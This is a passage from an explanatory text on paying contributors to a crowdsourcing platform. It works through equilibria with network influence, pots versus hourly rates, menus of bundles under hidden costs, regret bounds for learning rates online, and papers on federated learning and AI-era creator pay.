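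This payoff is a concave function of R. Each active contributor's hours are a fixed multiple of R, and the logarithm of a quantity that grows linearly with R is concave. Adding these logarithms, taking the logarithm of their sum, and subtracting R all preserve concavity. The active set doesn't change with R, so the payoff has none of the kinks that made the platform compare active sets under a single rate. It has a single peak, which bisection can find. With λ = 10 and the costs above, the best pot is about 4.07, and the two active contributors supply 0.98 and 0.65 units.

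Yang and colleagues simulated the scheme with 100 to 1,000 users and λ = 10, averaging each result over 100 runs. They drew each user's cost uniformly from a range between 1 and a maximum, which they varied from 1 to 10. Computing the equilibrium for 1,000 users took less than 0.5 milliseconds. The platform's payoff rose with the number of users, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and one user they tracked earned less as more users joined. With 1,000 users, widening the range of costs reduced the number who took part.

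Differences in cost can sharply reduce participation. If all 1,000 contributors have the same cost, they all take part. If their costs are spread evenly from 1 to 10, the entry rule admits only about 16, all with costs below roughly 1.15. A noise map that needs recordings from every district would receive them from only these few low-cost contributors, and a larger total reward would not help.

#### A pot or a rate

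In the second noise map, where costs rise with hours, the best pot for the three contributors is about $77. It brings in 11 hours and earns the platform $33, less than half of the $69.14 it earns by posting a single rate of $6.86 an hour. The pot works out to $6.98 an hour, slightly more than the posted rate, but the contributors record only half as many hours.

Contributors who share a fixed pot hold back because each extra hour lowers the implied rate on all the hours they have already recorded. With thousands of contributors, nobody's own hours would move the rate noticeably, and a pot would bring in nearly as much work as a posted rate of the same size. On a small platform, a pot brings in much less work, and its one clear advantage is that the platform knows in advance exactly what it will spend.

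### When one person's effort encourages another

In the pot, other people's hours reduce what a contributor earns per hour. Now suppose that the platform pays by the hour again, and that each hour contributor j records makes an hour worth g_ij dollars more to contributor i. Contributor i's payoff becomes

u_i = (r_i − ρ_i)x_i − (b_i/2)x_i² + x_i·Σ_j g_ij x_j

Candogan and colleagues use this payoff for customers, with a price in place of the reward, and *A Stackelberg Game Approach Towards Socially-Aware Incentive Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsensing* uses it for phone users. Both papers omit the factor of 1/2 from the quadratic term, so their b_i is half the curvature used here.

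The best response is

x_i = s_i · max(0, r_i − ρ_i + Σ_j g_ij x_j)

Other people's effort thus works like a lower reservation rate. If everybody is active, the best responses form a set of linear equations, b_i x_i − Σ_j g_ij x_j = r_i − ρ_i. With B for the diagonal matrix of the curvatures b_i and G for the table of influences g_ij, the solution is

x = (B − G)⁻¹(r − ρ)

The inverse matrix adds up chains of influence. A higher rate for Anna makes her record more, which makes Ben record more, which may encourage Anna to record even more.

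#### When there is one equilibrium

These chains have to die out. They do if

b_i > Σ_j g_ij for every contributor i

Under this condition, if everybody else adds an hour, contributor i adds less than an hour, so there can be only one equilibrium. Suppose there were two, and let D be the largest difference in any contributor's hours between them. Nobody else's hours differ by more than D, so that contributor's best response would differ by less than D, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning shows that contributors reach the equilibrium if they repeatedly adjust their hours in response to one another, and *A Stackelberg Game Approach* computes it this way. For example, if two people have b = 1, ρ = 0, a rate of $5 and influences of 0.4 in both directions, and both start from zero, they record 5 hours, then 7, 7.8 and 8.12, and settle at 8.33.

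Candogan and colleagues assume a stricter condition, in which b_i is more than twice the sum of influences.

If contributors influence each other too strongly, the model can predict unlimited effort, though in practice people run out of hours. Suppose two people each have b = 1, at most 10 free hours, and a reservation rate $2 above the posted rate, and each hour one records adds $1.50 to the value of every hour the other records. Neither will start alone, so both recording nothing is an equilibrium. But if both record 10 hours, each would record more if they could, so both recording 10 hours is also an equilibrium at the same posted rate. The platform can't predict its profit without knowing which equilibrium will occur.

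#### Paying for influence

To find the best personalised rates, it helps to let the platform choose the hours and work out the rates that bring them about. Bringing in x_i hours from contributor i takes a rate of r_i = ρ_i + b_i x_i − Σ_j g_ij x_j. The platform's profit is then

Σ_i (p − ρ_i)x_i − Σ_i b_i x_i² + Σ_i Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j

Each pair of contributors appears twice in the last sum, once for each direction of influence. Setting the derivative with respect to x_i to zero gives

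b_i x_i = (p − ρ_i)/2 + ½ Σ_j (g_ij + g_ji)x_j

Putting this back into the expression for r_i gives the rate:

r_i = (p + ρ_i)/2 + ½ Σ_j (g_ji − g_ij)x_j

This is the halfway rule plus a premium for contributor i's influence on others, minus an amount for their influence on contributor i.

Suppose Anna and Ben both have b = 1 and ρ = 0, an hour of work is worth $10 to the platform, and Anna influences Ben with g = 0.4 while Ben has no influence on Anna. Without influence, each would get $5 an hour and record 5 hours. With it, Anna gets $6.25 an hour and Ben gets $3.75, and each records 6.25 hours. Ben works as long as Anna for $2.50 an hour less because Anna's influence makes up the difference.

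| | Platform | Anna | Ben | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for both | $60 | $12.50 | $24.50 | $97 |
| $6.25 and $3.75 | $62.50 | $19.53 | $19.53 | $101.56 |

Personalising pay raises total surplus here, but it lowered total surplus on the noise map without influence. Anna would otherwise ignore the benefit Ben gets from her recordings when she chooses her hours, and the premium gives her a reason to take it into account.

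If Ben influences Anna as strongly as Anna influences Ben, the premium and the deduction cancel. Both get $5 again, although they now record 8.33 hours each and the platform earns $83.33. Candogan and colleagues prove that this holds for any network with symmetric ties, so even a contributor with many more connections than others gets no premium.

The premium can also exceed what the person's own work is worth. Suppose one person in a star network influences 99 others with g = 1, and everyone has b = 10, ρ = 0 and p = $10. The platform earns the most by paying everyone else $3.02 an hour and the central person $39.53, even though that person's hour is worth only $10 to it. The platform earns 33% more this way than by paying everyone $5.

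Candogan and colleagues simulate such a star and report a hundredfold gain from taking the network into account, but their stated payoff function implies a gain of 33%. Using a curvature of 5 instead of 10 reproduces the hundredfold gain, so the simulation probably dropped a factor of two.

In the star with curvature 5, the contributors' own condition holds easily, because nobody receives more than 1 in total influence. But with 100 followers instead of 99, the platform has no best set of rates, because it can always earn more by paying the centre more and letting the followers' extra effort cover the payment. Ruling this out also requires a limit on the influence that people exert. It is enough for each b_i to be larger than the average of the total influence on contributor i and the total influence by contributor i.

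#### One rate for a network

A platform that pays everyone the same rate cannot pay influential contributors extra, but influence still changes the best rate because it changes who takes part. Suppose that on the second noise map, each hour contributor 1, the campaigner, works makes an hour of contributor 3's own work worth 20 cents more to them. Contributor 3 then starts at a rate of $4.67 instead of $6.

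The people who take part at each rate no longer follow from reservation rates alone, so the platform can't just sort a list. Candogan and colleagues solve the seller's version of this problem by removing customers one at a time. They start with everybody, work out who would be the first to stop buying as the price rises, find the best price in the range where everybody buys, remove that customer and repeat. For rewards, the platform lowers the rate instead of raising a price:

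| Active set | Range of rates | Best rate in the range | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $4.67 to $10 | $6.56 | $92.08 |
| 1 and 2 | $2 to $4.67 | $4.67 | $64 |
| 1 | −$2 to $2 | $2 | $32 |

The best rate is $6.56, which is 30 cents lower than without influence and earns the platform $22.94 more. The misleading peak at $5.33 disappears because contributor 3 now joins before profit starts to fall.

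The order in which people drop out depends on a combination of their own taste for the service and their Bonacich centrality, a measure from sociology that counts a person's ties, the ties of those people, and so on, with less weight at each step. There are at most n groups to check, and each check involves inverting a matrix, so the number of operations grows with the fourth power of n. For 1,000 people that is around a trillion operations, which is manageable but far more than sorting a list requires.

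#### Two rates for a network

Suppose the platform has a standard rate and a higher one, both fixed in advance, and only has to decide who gets which. Candogan and colleagues prove that the pricing version of this problem is NP-hard. If contributors did not influence one another, the platform could decide for each person separately.

The pricing problem is hard because contributors influence one another. A higher rate for Anna makes Ben record more, and the platform gains most from Ben's extra hours if he is on the lower rate, where it keeps more of each hour's value. The platform would therefore like to put people who influence each other on different rates. In a large network it can't do this for every pair, because with only two rates, any three people who all influence one another must include two on the same rate. Choosing the best compromise is a form of the maximum-cut problem, which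 is to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Maximum cut is known to be NP-hard, and the proof that the pricing problem is also NP-hard turns any maximum-cut problem into a pricing problem.

The platform can still get close to the best possible profit by replacing the either/or choices between two prices with a smoother problem that a computer can solve quickly, then randomly rounding the solution back to the two prices. On average, this method achieves at least 87.8% of that profit, which Candogan and colleagues round to 88%. The guarantee requires a condition on the numbers, which holds, for example, when the two prices are close together. When the condition fails, the platform can still use the method, but the 88% guarantee no longer applies.

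#### Knowing only how connected people are

A platform rarely knows who influences whom. *A Stackelberg Game Approach* considers a platform that knows only how ties are distributed. Every tie has strength γ, and every contributor has reservation rate ρ and curvature 1. The number of people who influence a contributor varies, with mean h̄ and variance σ². Contributors know how many people influence them, but only the distribution for everyone else. The equilibrium is unique if γ times the largest possible number of ties is less than 1.

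The platform values x hours from one person at px − τx², so τ measures how fast the value of further hours falls. It can only offer one rate, and the best one is

r = ρ + (p − ρ)(1 − γh̄) / (2[1 − γh̄ + τ(1 + γ²σ²)])

If τ = 0, ties drop out of the formula for the best rate and the halfway rule returns, so ties bring in more work at the same rate. They lower the rate only if τ is positive, because the extra work then makes further hours less valuable. With the paper's parameters (ρ = 14, p = 200, τ = 0.5, γ = 0.01, h̄ = 20 and σ² = 10), the best rate is 71.2, compared with 76 without ties, and average effort is 71.5 instead of 62. The variance changes the rate by only 0.02, so a platform with similar numbers mainly needs a decent estimate of the average number of ties.

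If the platform learns how many ties each person has, it pays more to people who influence many others and less to people whom many others influence. The gain from paying this way shrinks as people's numbers of ties become more alike. The next section covers the separate problem of hidden contributor costs.

#### Does everybody contribute?

The matrix formula x = (B − G)⁻¹(r − ρ) is valid only if all users take part. *A Stackelberg Game Approach* first derives the best response with its floor at zero, then assumes that all users take part and drops the floor, but this assumption fails under the paper's default parameters.

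The simulation has 50 users with a unit cost of 15 and intrinsic values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 15 and variance 2. The best single rate is close to 1, because the rates of all 50 users add up to about 50. Without ties, a user works only if their intrinsic value is above 14, and about 24% of users fall below that. (If the 2 is a standard deviation, the share is 31%.) The assumption that every user works still fails with ties included, because the average tie is only 0.05 and the average effort about 0.03.

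As in the noise-map example where contributor 3 had very little free time, the formula counts negative effort and gives too high a rate. If users with negative effort supply nothing instead, the best single rate without ties is about 0.6, which earns the platform roughly 7% more than a rate of 1. The paper's charts show totals, so the error is easy to miss. Candogan and colleagues avoid the error by removing people one at a time.

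The simulation draws the ties from a normal distribution with mean 0.05 and variance 1, so nearly half of them are negative, meaning that those users discourage each other from contributing. When some ties are negative, the uniqueness proof applies only if the absolute sizes of each user's ties add up to less than 30, and here they add up to about 39. The equilibrium is probably still unique, because positive and negative ties largely offset one another, but the proof does not establish this.

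### Where equilibrium fails or rewards backfire

The models above have well-behaved equilibria because each contributor's best response changes smoothly with what the others do. Several recent papers on AI study reward schemes where such equilibria are less certain, or where an equilibrium exists but defeats the purpose of the reward.

#### Federated learning

In federated learning, many parties train one model together without handing over their data. Each trains a copy on its own data, and a central server combines the copies. The server needs parties whose data resemble the overall mix, because training is slower if, for example, one hospital has only lung X-rays and another has only knee X-rays.

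Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, model the server as a leader that sets the scale of the payments. Each party then decides how much effort to put into collecting data that would make its mix more balanced. The server can't see that effort, so it compares each party's model with that of another party picked at random, and pays more when a theoretical limit on the gap between them is smaller. One party's pay therefore depends on another's effort.

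The paper's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if other parties' effort raises a party's payoff only at a limited rate and a party's own effort never lowers its payoff. Without the first condition, a tiny change by one party could have an outsized effect on the others, and there might be no equilibrium. Under the second condition, everybody making the maximum effort is always an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where parties stop partway because of the cost. The paper's formula for the best effort describes those cases. Proving that an equilibrium exists there needs a different argument, such as the one in *A Stackelberg Game Approach*, which relies on each payoff being concave in the person's own effort.

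Pang and colleagues also ran experiments with image classifiers. The payoffs of four randomly chosen parties stayed roughly stable during training, and they interpreted this as a sign of equilibrium. Stable payoffs alone would be weak evidence, because payoffs can also be stable when parties don't adjust their efforts. They also varied one party's effort while holding the others fixed, and that party earned clearly more at the predicted effort than at the alternatives. When collecting data costs too much, nobody takes part in equilibrium, as in the example of the empty noise map.

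#### Bonuses for creators who could use AI

A reward with a threshold can leave the game with no equilibrium. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where each creator either makes a piece by hand, at a cost, or has an AI model produce one for free, without controlling what kind of piece it produces. Without intervention, AI oversupplies some niches and undersupplies others, which lowers the audience's engagement and the platform's income. The platform can't tell AI content from human content, so it pays a bonus for any piece that earns at least a certain amount. Pieces in undersupplied niches earn the most, and creators have to make those by hand.

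An equilibrium exists when the bonus is moderate. Enough creators work by hand in each niche that receives the bonus to push earnings down to exactly the threshold, where creators are indifferent between working by hand and using AI. Chaimanowong proves that no equilibrium exists if the bonus is too large. In that case, every creator with a taste for a niche wants to work by hand as long as the niche earns at least the threshold. The added pieces push earnings below the threshold, and the bonus disappears. Every creator then prefers AI, so the niche empties and earnings rise again.

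Bonuses that depend only on the kind of content, not on its current quantity, always have an equilibrium. The best such bonus goes to content that audiences want and AI rarely produces. The platform would need to know how likely an AI model is to produce each piece, which amounts to having a good AI detector. Chaimanowong also argues informally that the problem with quantity-based bonuses may be milder in practice. With a finite number of creators, earnings are noisy, so a creator near the threshold sees the chance of a bonus change gradually. This seems plausible, but creators could still swing back and forth if a platform publishes a sharp threshold and updates it every day.

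#### Paying creators for training data

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, study what happens if a platform has to share its AI income with creators. The platform sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside content from an AI trained on both. It sets one price for the creators' work and another for AI content. Creators who leave take their training data with them.

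In the paper's example, one creator's work has a quality of 0.7 and the other's 0.4, and each receives 30% of the income from their own sales. If the platform pays for data, they also split 30% of the AI income.

| | No pay for data | Pay for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI content | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Customers of the better creator | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers of the weaker creator | 4.9% | 0% |
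| Customers of the AI | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Better creator's gain after costs | 0.028 | 0.081 |
| Weaker creator's gain after costs | 0 | 0.071 |
| Consumers' gain | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| Platform's profit | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The AI is equally good and costs the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the platform keeps the weaker creator's data. If it doesn't pay for data, it has to hold down the price of creators' work so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay. When it pays for data, the weaker creator's share of AI income is enough to keep them, so the platform can raise the price of creators' work and move customers to the AI. As the AI improves further, the better creator loses their remaining customers too.

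The payment backfires if it was meant to keep people buying human work, but not if it was meant to protect creators' incomes. Both creators earn more, and total surplus rises because more people get content that matches their taste. Consumers lose nearly all their gains, because the AI's price equals the full value of its content to them. In this example the platform earns less when it pays, so it would pay only if the law required it.

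Luo and colleagues' model can also have multiple equilibria. At some prices, the AI earns money only if both creators contribute data. If neither contributes, neither gains by contributing alone, so both withholding and both contributing can be equilibria. Luo and colleagues assume that creators settle on the outcome that is better for both. That is reasonable for two creators who can talk to each other, but a platform that offers to pay a hundred thousand creators for data might receive none.

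## Setting rewards when types are hidden

Until now the platform has known every contributor's reservation rate and response slope. A real platform usually has only a rough idea of the crowd. It may know that most people want a few dollars an hour and that some would record for nothing, but not which newcomer is which. Contributors know their own types and have a reason to hide them. For example, on the second noise map, contributor 1 gets $4 an hour if the platform knows their reservation rate is −$2, but would get $8 by passing for someone with a reservation rate of $6.

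A platform that knows only the distribution of types can post one rate that does well on average, or it can offer several packages of work and pay and let each contributor choose one. If it doesn't know even the distribution, it can post rates, see how contributors respond and adjust.

### One rate for an unknown crowd

With one rate, the platform maximises its expected profit from a contributor drawn at random:

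(p − r) · E[x(r)]

Here E[x(r)] is the average number of hours people record at rate r, including those who record none. It equals the total supply curve divided by the number of people, so the platform can find its single rate as before, without knowing each person's type.

Suppose reservation rates are spread evenly between $0 and $10, everybody has b = 1, and an hour is worth p = $10 to the platform. At a rate of r, a share r/10 of people take part, and they record r/2 hours on average, so E[x(r)] = r²/20 and profit is (10 − r)r²/20. Profit is highest at r = 20/3, or about $6.67, where the platform earns $7.41 per person who sees the offer. The elasticity of supply is 2 at every rate, so the elasticity rule gives the same rate.

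As on the noise map, the halfway rule has to use the average reservation rate of only the people who take part. Using the whole crowd's average of $5 gives a reward of $7.50 and a profit of $7.03. At a reward of $6.67, the people who take part have an average of $3.33, and the rule gives $6.67 again.

A platform that knew everybody's type and could personalise the hourly rate would earn $8.33 per person. Not knowing types therefore costs it 92 cents per person, or 11%.

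### A menu of bundles

The platform can sometimes earn much more if it stops paying by the hour. Suppose a contributor's reservation rate is either $2 or $4 with equal odds, and again b = 1 and p = $10. The platform offers bundles, each with a required number of hours and a total payment, and contributors pick one or decline. A contributor who records x hours for t dollars gains

t − ρx − x²/2

If the platform could tell the two types apart, it would ask each to work until the last hour cost them $10, which is 8 hours for the low-cost type (ρ = $2) and 6 hours for the high-cost type (ρ = $4). It would pay exactly what those hours cost them, $48 and $42, and earn $32 from the low-cost type and $18 from the high-cost type, an average of $25.

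When types are hidden, the platform can't stop the low-cost contributor from choosing the smaller bundle. That contributor gains nothing from 8 hours for $48 but gains 42 − 12 − 18 = $12 from 6 hours for $42. Every contributor therefore takes the smaller bundle, and the platform earns $18 from each.

The platform has to raise the payment for the 8-hour bundle to $60 to keep the low-cost contributor from choosing the 6-hour bundle. The extra $12 is an information rent, which the low-cost contributor earns because the platform cannot tell the two types apart. It equals $2 for each hour in the 6-hour bundle, because the low-cost contributor's hourly cost is $2 lower than the high-cost contributor's. The platform's average profit is now $19.

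The size of the rent depends on the hours in the smaller bundle, so the platform gains by shrinking that bundle. If it asks the high-cost type for x_H hours, the average profit is

½(32 − 2x_H) + ½(6x_H − x_H²/2)

Cutting the sixth hour loses little, because that hour costs the high-cost type nearly the $10 it is worth, and each hour cut saves $2 of rent. At x_H = 4, the loss from cutting further equals the rent saved. The best menu therefore offers 8 hours for $56 or 4 hours for $24. The platform earns $24 from the low-cost type and $16 from the high-cost type, an average of $20.

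Each type's gain from each bundle shows whether anyone has a reason to take the wrong one:

| | 8 hours for $56 | 4 hours for $24 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost type (ρ = $2) | $8 | $8 |
| High-cost type (ρ = $4) | −$8 | $0 |

The high-cost type would lose money on the large bundle. The low-cost type is indifferent between the two bundles, so the platform can make it prefer the large one by adding a cent to the $56. Adding a cent to the $24 as well would give the high-cost type a reason to join.

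| Scheme | Hours (low-cost, high-cost) | Platform's average profit | Low-cost type's gain | High-cost type's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types known, any payment allowed | 8, 6 | $25 | $0 | $0 |
| Best menu | 8, 4 | $20 | $8 | $0 |
| One bundle, 6 hours for $42 | 6, 6 | $18 | $12 | $0 |
| Types known, hourly rates of $6 and $7 | 4, 3 | $12.50 | $8 | $4.50 |
| One hourly rate, $6.50 | 4.5, 2.5 | $12.25 | $10.13 | $3.13 |

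In this example, the form of payment matters far more than information about types. The platform earns more by offering everyone the same bundle, without knowing their types, than by paying perfectly personalised hourly rates. Like the entry fee combined with a $10 rate, a bundle lets the platform set hours and pay separately.

Average total surplus is also higher under the menu, $24 compared with $18.88 under the single rate, because contributors work more. But they get only $4 of it on average, compared with $6.63 under the single rate.

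The high-cost type's bundle depends on how common the other type is. If a share q of contributors are low-cost, the best size for it is

x_H = 6 − 2q/(1 − q)

At q = 0.6, the offer for high-cost contributors shrinks to 3 hours. Once three quarters of the crowd are low-cost, the platform drops the offer, and high-cost contributors get no work even though their first hours are worth much more than they cost.

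The menu also reverses the pay gap between enthusiasts and other contributors. Under personalised rates, enthusiasts, who have the lower reservation rate, earned less per hour. Under the menu, they earn $7 an hour and the others earn $6, with both types choosing from the same list.

Bundles have practical weaknesses, though. Two high-cost contributors could share an account, record 4 hours each and split the $56. Each would get $28 instead of $24, and the platform would earn $24 from the pair instead of $32. A contributor who falls ill after seven of the eight hours gets nothing unless the platform makes an exception. An hourly rate avoids both problems because it pays the same for every hour.

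#### Many types

The same reasoning extends to a whole range of reservation rates. Each extra hour that the platform asks of people at ρ raises the rent it owes to everybody below ρ. Economists fold this into the virtual cost, an idea from Roger Myerson's theory of auctions. The platform should choose hours as if a contributor's reservation rate were

ρ + G(ρ)/g(ρ)

where G(ρ) is the share of people with lower reservation rates and g(ρ) measures how densely people are packed around ρ. If this quantity doesn't rise steadily with ρ, the platform has to give some neighbouring types the same bundle.

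When reservation rates are spread evenly from $0 to $10, a contributor with reservation rate ρ has a virtual cost of 2ρ. The platform wants 10 − 2ρ hours from each contributor whose rate is below $5 and none from the others. It can get this by paying 5x + x²/4 dollars for x hours. The first hour then pays about $5, and the rate rises by 50 cents with each further hour, so the tenth pays nearly $10.

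This schedule earns $8.33 per person, 12.5% more than the $7.41 from the single rate. In the two-type example, the menu earned 63% more than the single rate. With two types, the platform can fit each bundle closely, but with a wide spread of types it gives up more in rent.

#### When the platform cannot count hours

To use a bundle, the platform must check that the contributor did the work. If the platform sees only results, such as whether a finished stretch of map passes a quality test, a contributor can take the larger payment and put in less effort.

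*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) studies this combination of hidden effort and hidden cost. An agent has a private cost per unit of effort and picks one of several effort levels, each of which leads to results with known probabilities. The payer can attach any non-negative payment to each result. If effort were visible, the payer could bring about any plan in which people with higher costs do no more work than people with lower costs. Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen prove that this condition is not enough when effort is hidden, because an agent can pick a bundle of effort and payments meant for another type and also depart from the effort it calls for. A plan works only if no weighted mix of types and effort levels would produce the same results at a lower total cost. When the number of effort levels is fixed, an algorithm can find the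 best menu of bundles in polynomial time.

### Learning the rate by trial

All of this requires knowing the distribution of types. If a platform doesn't know the distribution, it can run an experiment to estimate how people respond, which the next section covers, or it can learn while it operates.

*Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) models a requester on a site for paid online tasks. In each round, the requester posts payment terms and a randomly drawn worker decides how hard to work. The requester sees the quality of the result but never the worker's type or effort, and then adjusts the terms for the next round.

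Researchers score such methods by their regret, which is the profit that the best single rate would have earned over all rounds minus the profit that the method earned. For the evenly spread crowd, the best single rate earns $7.41 per person. A platform that tries $5 on a hundred people and $8 on another hundred earns $6.25 and $6.40 per person, so its regret is about $216. If it then settles on $8, its regret grows by about $1 with every arrival. Under a good method, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Regret leaves out any extra profit that a menu would have earned.

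Much of this literature is about linear contracts, which pay a fixed share of the value of the result. If every hour is worth $10, a share of two thirds is the same as $6.67 an hour.

#### How fast a platform can learn

The simplest method tests an evenly spaced grid of rates and gradually concentrates on those that earn the platform the most. A finer grid contains a rate closer to the best one but takes longer to test. With the best spacing, regret grows like T^(2/3). *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains that this works because a rate slightly above the best one loses the platform little. Hours never fall when the rate rises, so a rate 5 cents above the best one costs the platform at most 5 cents per hour worked.

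Ho and colleagues' method refines the grid only where profits look promising. Its regret grows like T^((d+1)/(d+2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where d measures how hard the case is. At d = 1 this is T^(2/3) again, and regret grows more slowly in easier cases. Their analysis assumes that more effort makes good results more likely, and it measures regret against a chosen list of candidate payment rules, such as all those that pay in whole cents.

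*The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (2022) showed that no method for linear contracts can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3), but its proof relies on agents whose number of effort levels grows with T. *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) gave a method with lower regret for agents with few effort levels. With n effort levels and one type of agent, the method's regret grows like √(nT), and no method can do better as long as n is at most T^(1/3). With d types, it grows like √(ndT).

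Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, lets effort vary continuously and shows that learning a linear reward is then the same problem as learning what price to charge for a product, with the share the platform keeps acting as the price. If the profit curve is smooth, bends downwards and has one peak, the platform can achieve regret of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. The noise map doesn't meet this condition because its profit peaks at both $5.33 and $6.86.

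The table compares these growth rates over a million rounds, assuming the platform can earn at most $1 per round. It ignores constants and logarithmic factors, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

| Situation | Regret grows like | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth profit curve with one peak | √T | $1,000 |
| One type, 10 effort levels | √(10T) | $3,200 |
| 10 types, 10 effort levels | √(100T) | $10,000 |
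| Linear reward, any types | T^(2/3) | $10,000 |
| Separate payment for each of 10 results | at least T^(11/12) | $316,000 |

The last row covers platforms that set a separate payment for each possible result. In the worst case, such a platform can lose about a third of everything it might have earned. Dütting and colleagues note that this worst case requires the number of effort levels to grow exponentially with the number of results. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) reduces the regret to T^(3/4) when agents differ only in cost. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm can compute near-optimal contracts in this setting, so the method isn't practical at scale.

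Regret grows more slowly, roughly like √T, if the platform learns each contributor's type after the round, according to *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025). A platform that already has a sample of past contributors' types can set rewards without trial rounds. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) shows that the sample size required to come within ε of the best linear reward with probability 1 − δ is proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε². Halving ε therefore quadruples the required sample, while cutting δ tenfold usually increases it by less.

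#### Why thresholds slow learning

Supply on the noise map rises without jumps, but a fixed cost of joining can cause one, as when contributor 2 needed a data plan and supply jumped by four hours at $4. Posting $3.99 would lose all four hours, while posting $4.01 would overpay by only a few cents. To find such a threshold, the platform has to post rates on both sides of it. Because hours fluctuate from week to week, it must do so many times, and smaller jumps take longer to detect.

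Earlier methods tried to find every jump and wasted many rounds on tiny ones. Bacchiocchi and colleagues' method searches for large jumps first, uses them to discard rates that clearly earn too little, and then halves the size of jump it searches for. By the time it searches for small jumps, the remaining rates are all nearly as good as the best.

Zuo calls the examples behind the T^(2/3) limit somewhat contrived. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) weakens that criticism. It considers agents who only decide whether to work, with types drawn from a continuous distribution, and shows that every method has regret of at least order T^(2/3). Many people with one threshold each apparently slow learning as much as one person with many thresholds. The paper also gives a method that achieves regret of order T^(2/3) even if an adversary picks who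 arrives in each round. The method has to learn only one number, the difference in expected pay between working and not working.

#### Contributors who hold back

These bounds assume that contributors respond only to the current rate. That is reasonable when each contributor is new, but not when the same people return every week. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study the ratchet effect, in which patient followers mislead the leader's learning method.

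Suppose the platform spends four weeks learning contributor 1's type and then fixes a personalised rate permanently. If contributor 1 is honest, they get $4 an hour and gain $18 a week. But they could imitate somebody with a reservation rate of $2 by recording 4 hours a week fewer than they would like. This costs them $8 a week during the trial, but the platform then sets their rate at $6 and they gain $32 a week. The extra $14 a week makes up for the trial losses in under three weeks.

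Haghtalab and colleagues use learning methods that tolerate slightly wrong replies, and they make sure that the replies are only slightly wrong. Zuo does this for linear rewards by having the platform ignore the most recent rounds when it decides which rates to drop. A contributor who holds back then loses money now and benefits only after the delay. Regret stays near √T if contributors discount future gains at a fixed rate, their cost curves bend upwards, profit has a single smooth peak, and the platform announces its rule and keeps to it.

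The delay works well only if contributors are impatient. If contributor 1 values a dollar next week at 90 cents today, waiting 16 weeks from the start of the trial before changing the rate is enough to make the bluff unprofitable. If they value it at 99 cents, the platform would have to wait more than seven years.

A platform with one common rate is easier to protect from manipulation, since one person among thousands barely affects what it learns. Personalised rates are the most exposed, and the platform may not suspect a problem. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) models an agent with long-term interests who hides some of the actions they can take. The principal infers the agent's abilities from past behaviour and doesn't know that anyone is distorting the record.

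### How much a simple rate gives up

A platform that learns the best single rate still earns less than it could with a menu. In the two-type example, the loss was nearly 40% of the menu's profit. Several theorems bound this loss in general, but the bounds depend heavily on the theorems' assumptions.

#### A fixed budget

*Optimal Anonymous Independent Reward Scheme Design* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2022) studies a content platform that wants to maximize total quality within a budget. The platform may use any reward rule that is the same for everyone and depends only on the quality of a person's own work. It knows the distribution of contributors' types but not each person's type, and it has to stay within budget only on average. A type scales a person's costs up or down, the marginal cost of quality never falls as quality rises, and zero quality costs nothing. Under these assumptions, the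 best linear reward achieves at least half the total quality of the best reward of any shape.

If the best linear rate spends the whole budget, no scheme with the same budget can bring in more than twice as many units. If that rate is r and it brings in Y units, the budget is rY. Every contributor has stopped where another unit would cost them at least r. A scheme that brought in more than 2Y units would need more than Y extra units, which would cost contributors more than rY. Payments have to cover contributors' costs, so the scheme would exceed the budget.

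This argument doesn't depend on types being hidden, so the linear rate gets at least half of what a platform could buy if it knew everyone's type and paid only their costs. The argument also doesn't assume that a contributor's type scales their whole cost, so it applies to the noise map as long as nobody would record unpaid.

No better guarantee is possible. Suppose the budget is $1 and there is one contributor, whose first hour of work costs them almost nothing and whose further hours cost them slightly more than $1 each. The platform could offer $1 for nearly two hours of work, and the contributor would just break even. An hourly rate gets the platform only one hour, because at $1 an hour the contributor stops after the first, and a rate high enough to bring in more would exceed the budget.

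In the two-type example, a single rate does much better than half. At $6.50 per hour, the platform pays $22.75 per person and gets 3.5 hours on average. With the same money, it would get 4.1 hours from the best menu and 4.5 hours if it knew everyone's type.

Chen and colleagues also find that the best reward of any shape is a step function with at most as many steps as there are types. The increase at each step just covers one type's extra cost of reaching it. In the two-type menu, the steps are at 4 and 8 hours, and the reward rises by $32 at the second step, which is exactly what hours five to eight cost the low-cost type. If costs don't rise steadily, finding the best reward is NP-hard.

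A shared pot has no guarantee by this measure. If an hour of work costs one contributor $1 and another $10, a $100 pot brings in 9 hours, because the cheaper contributor can secure most of it with very little work. The same $100 could buy 100 hours from that contributor alone.

#### Profit when costs are hidden

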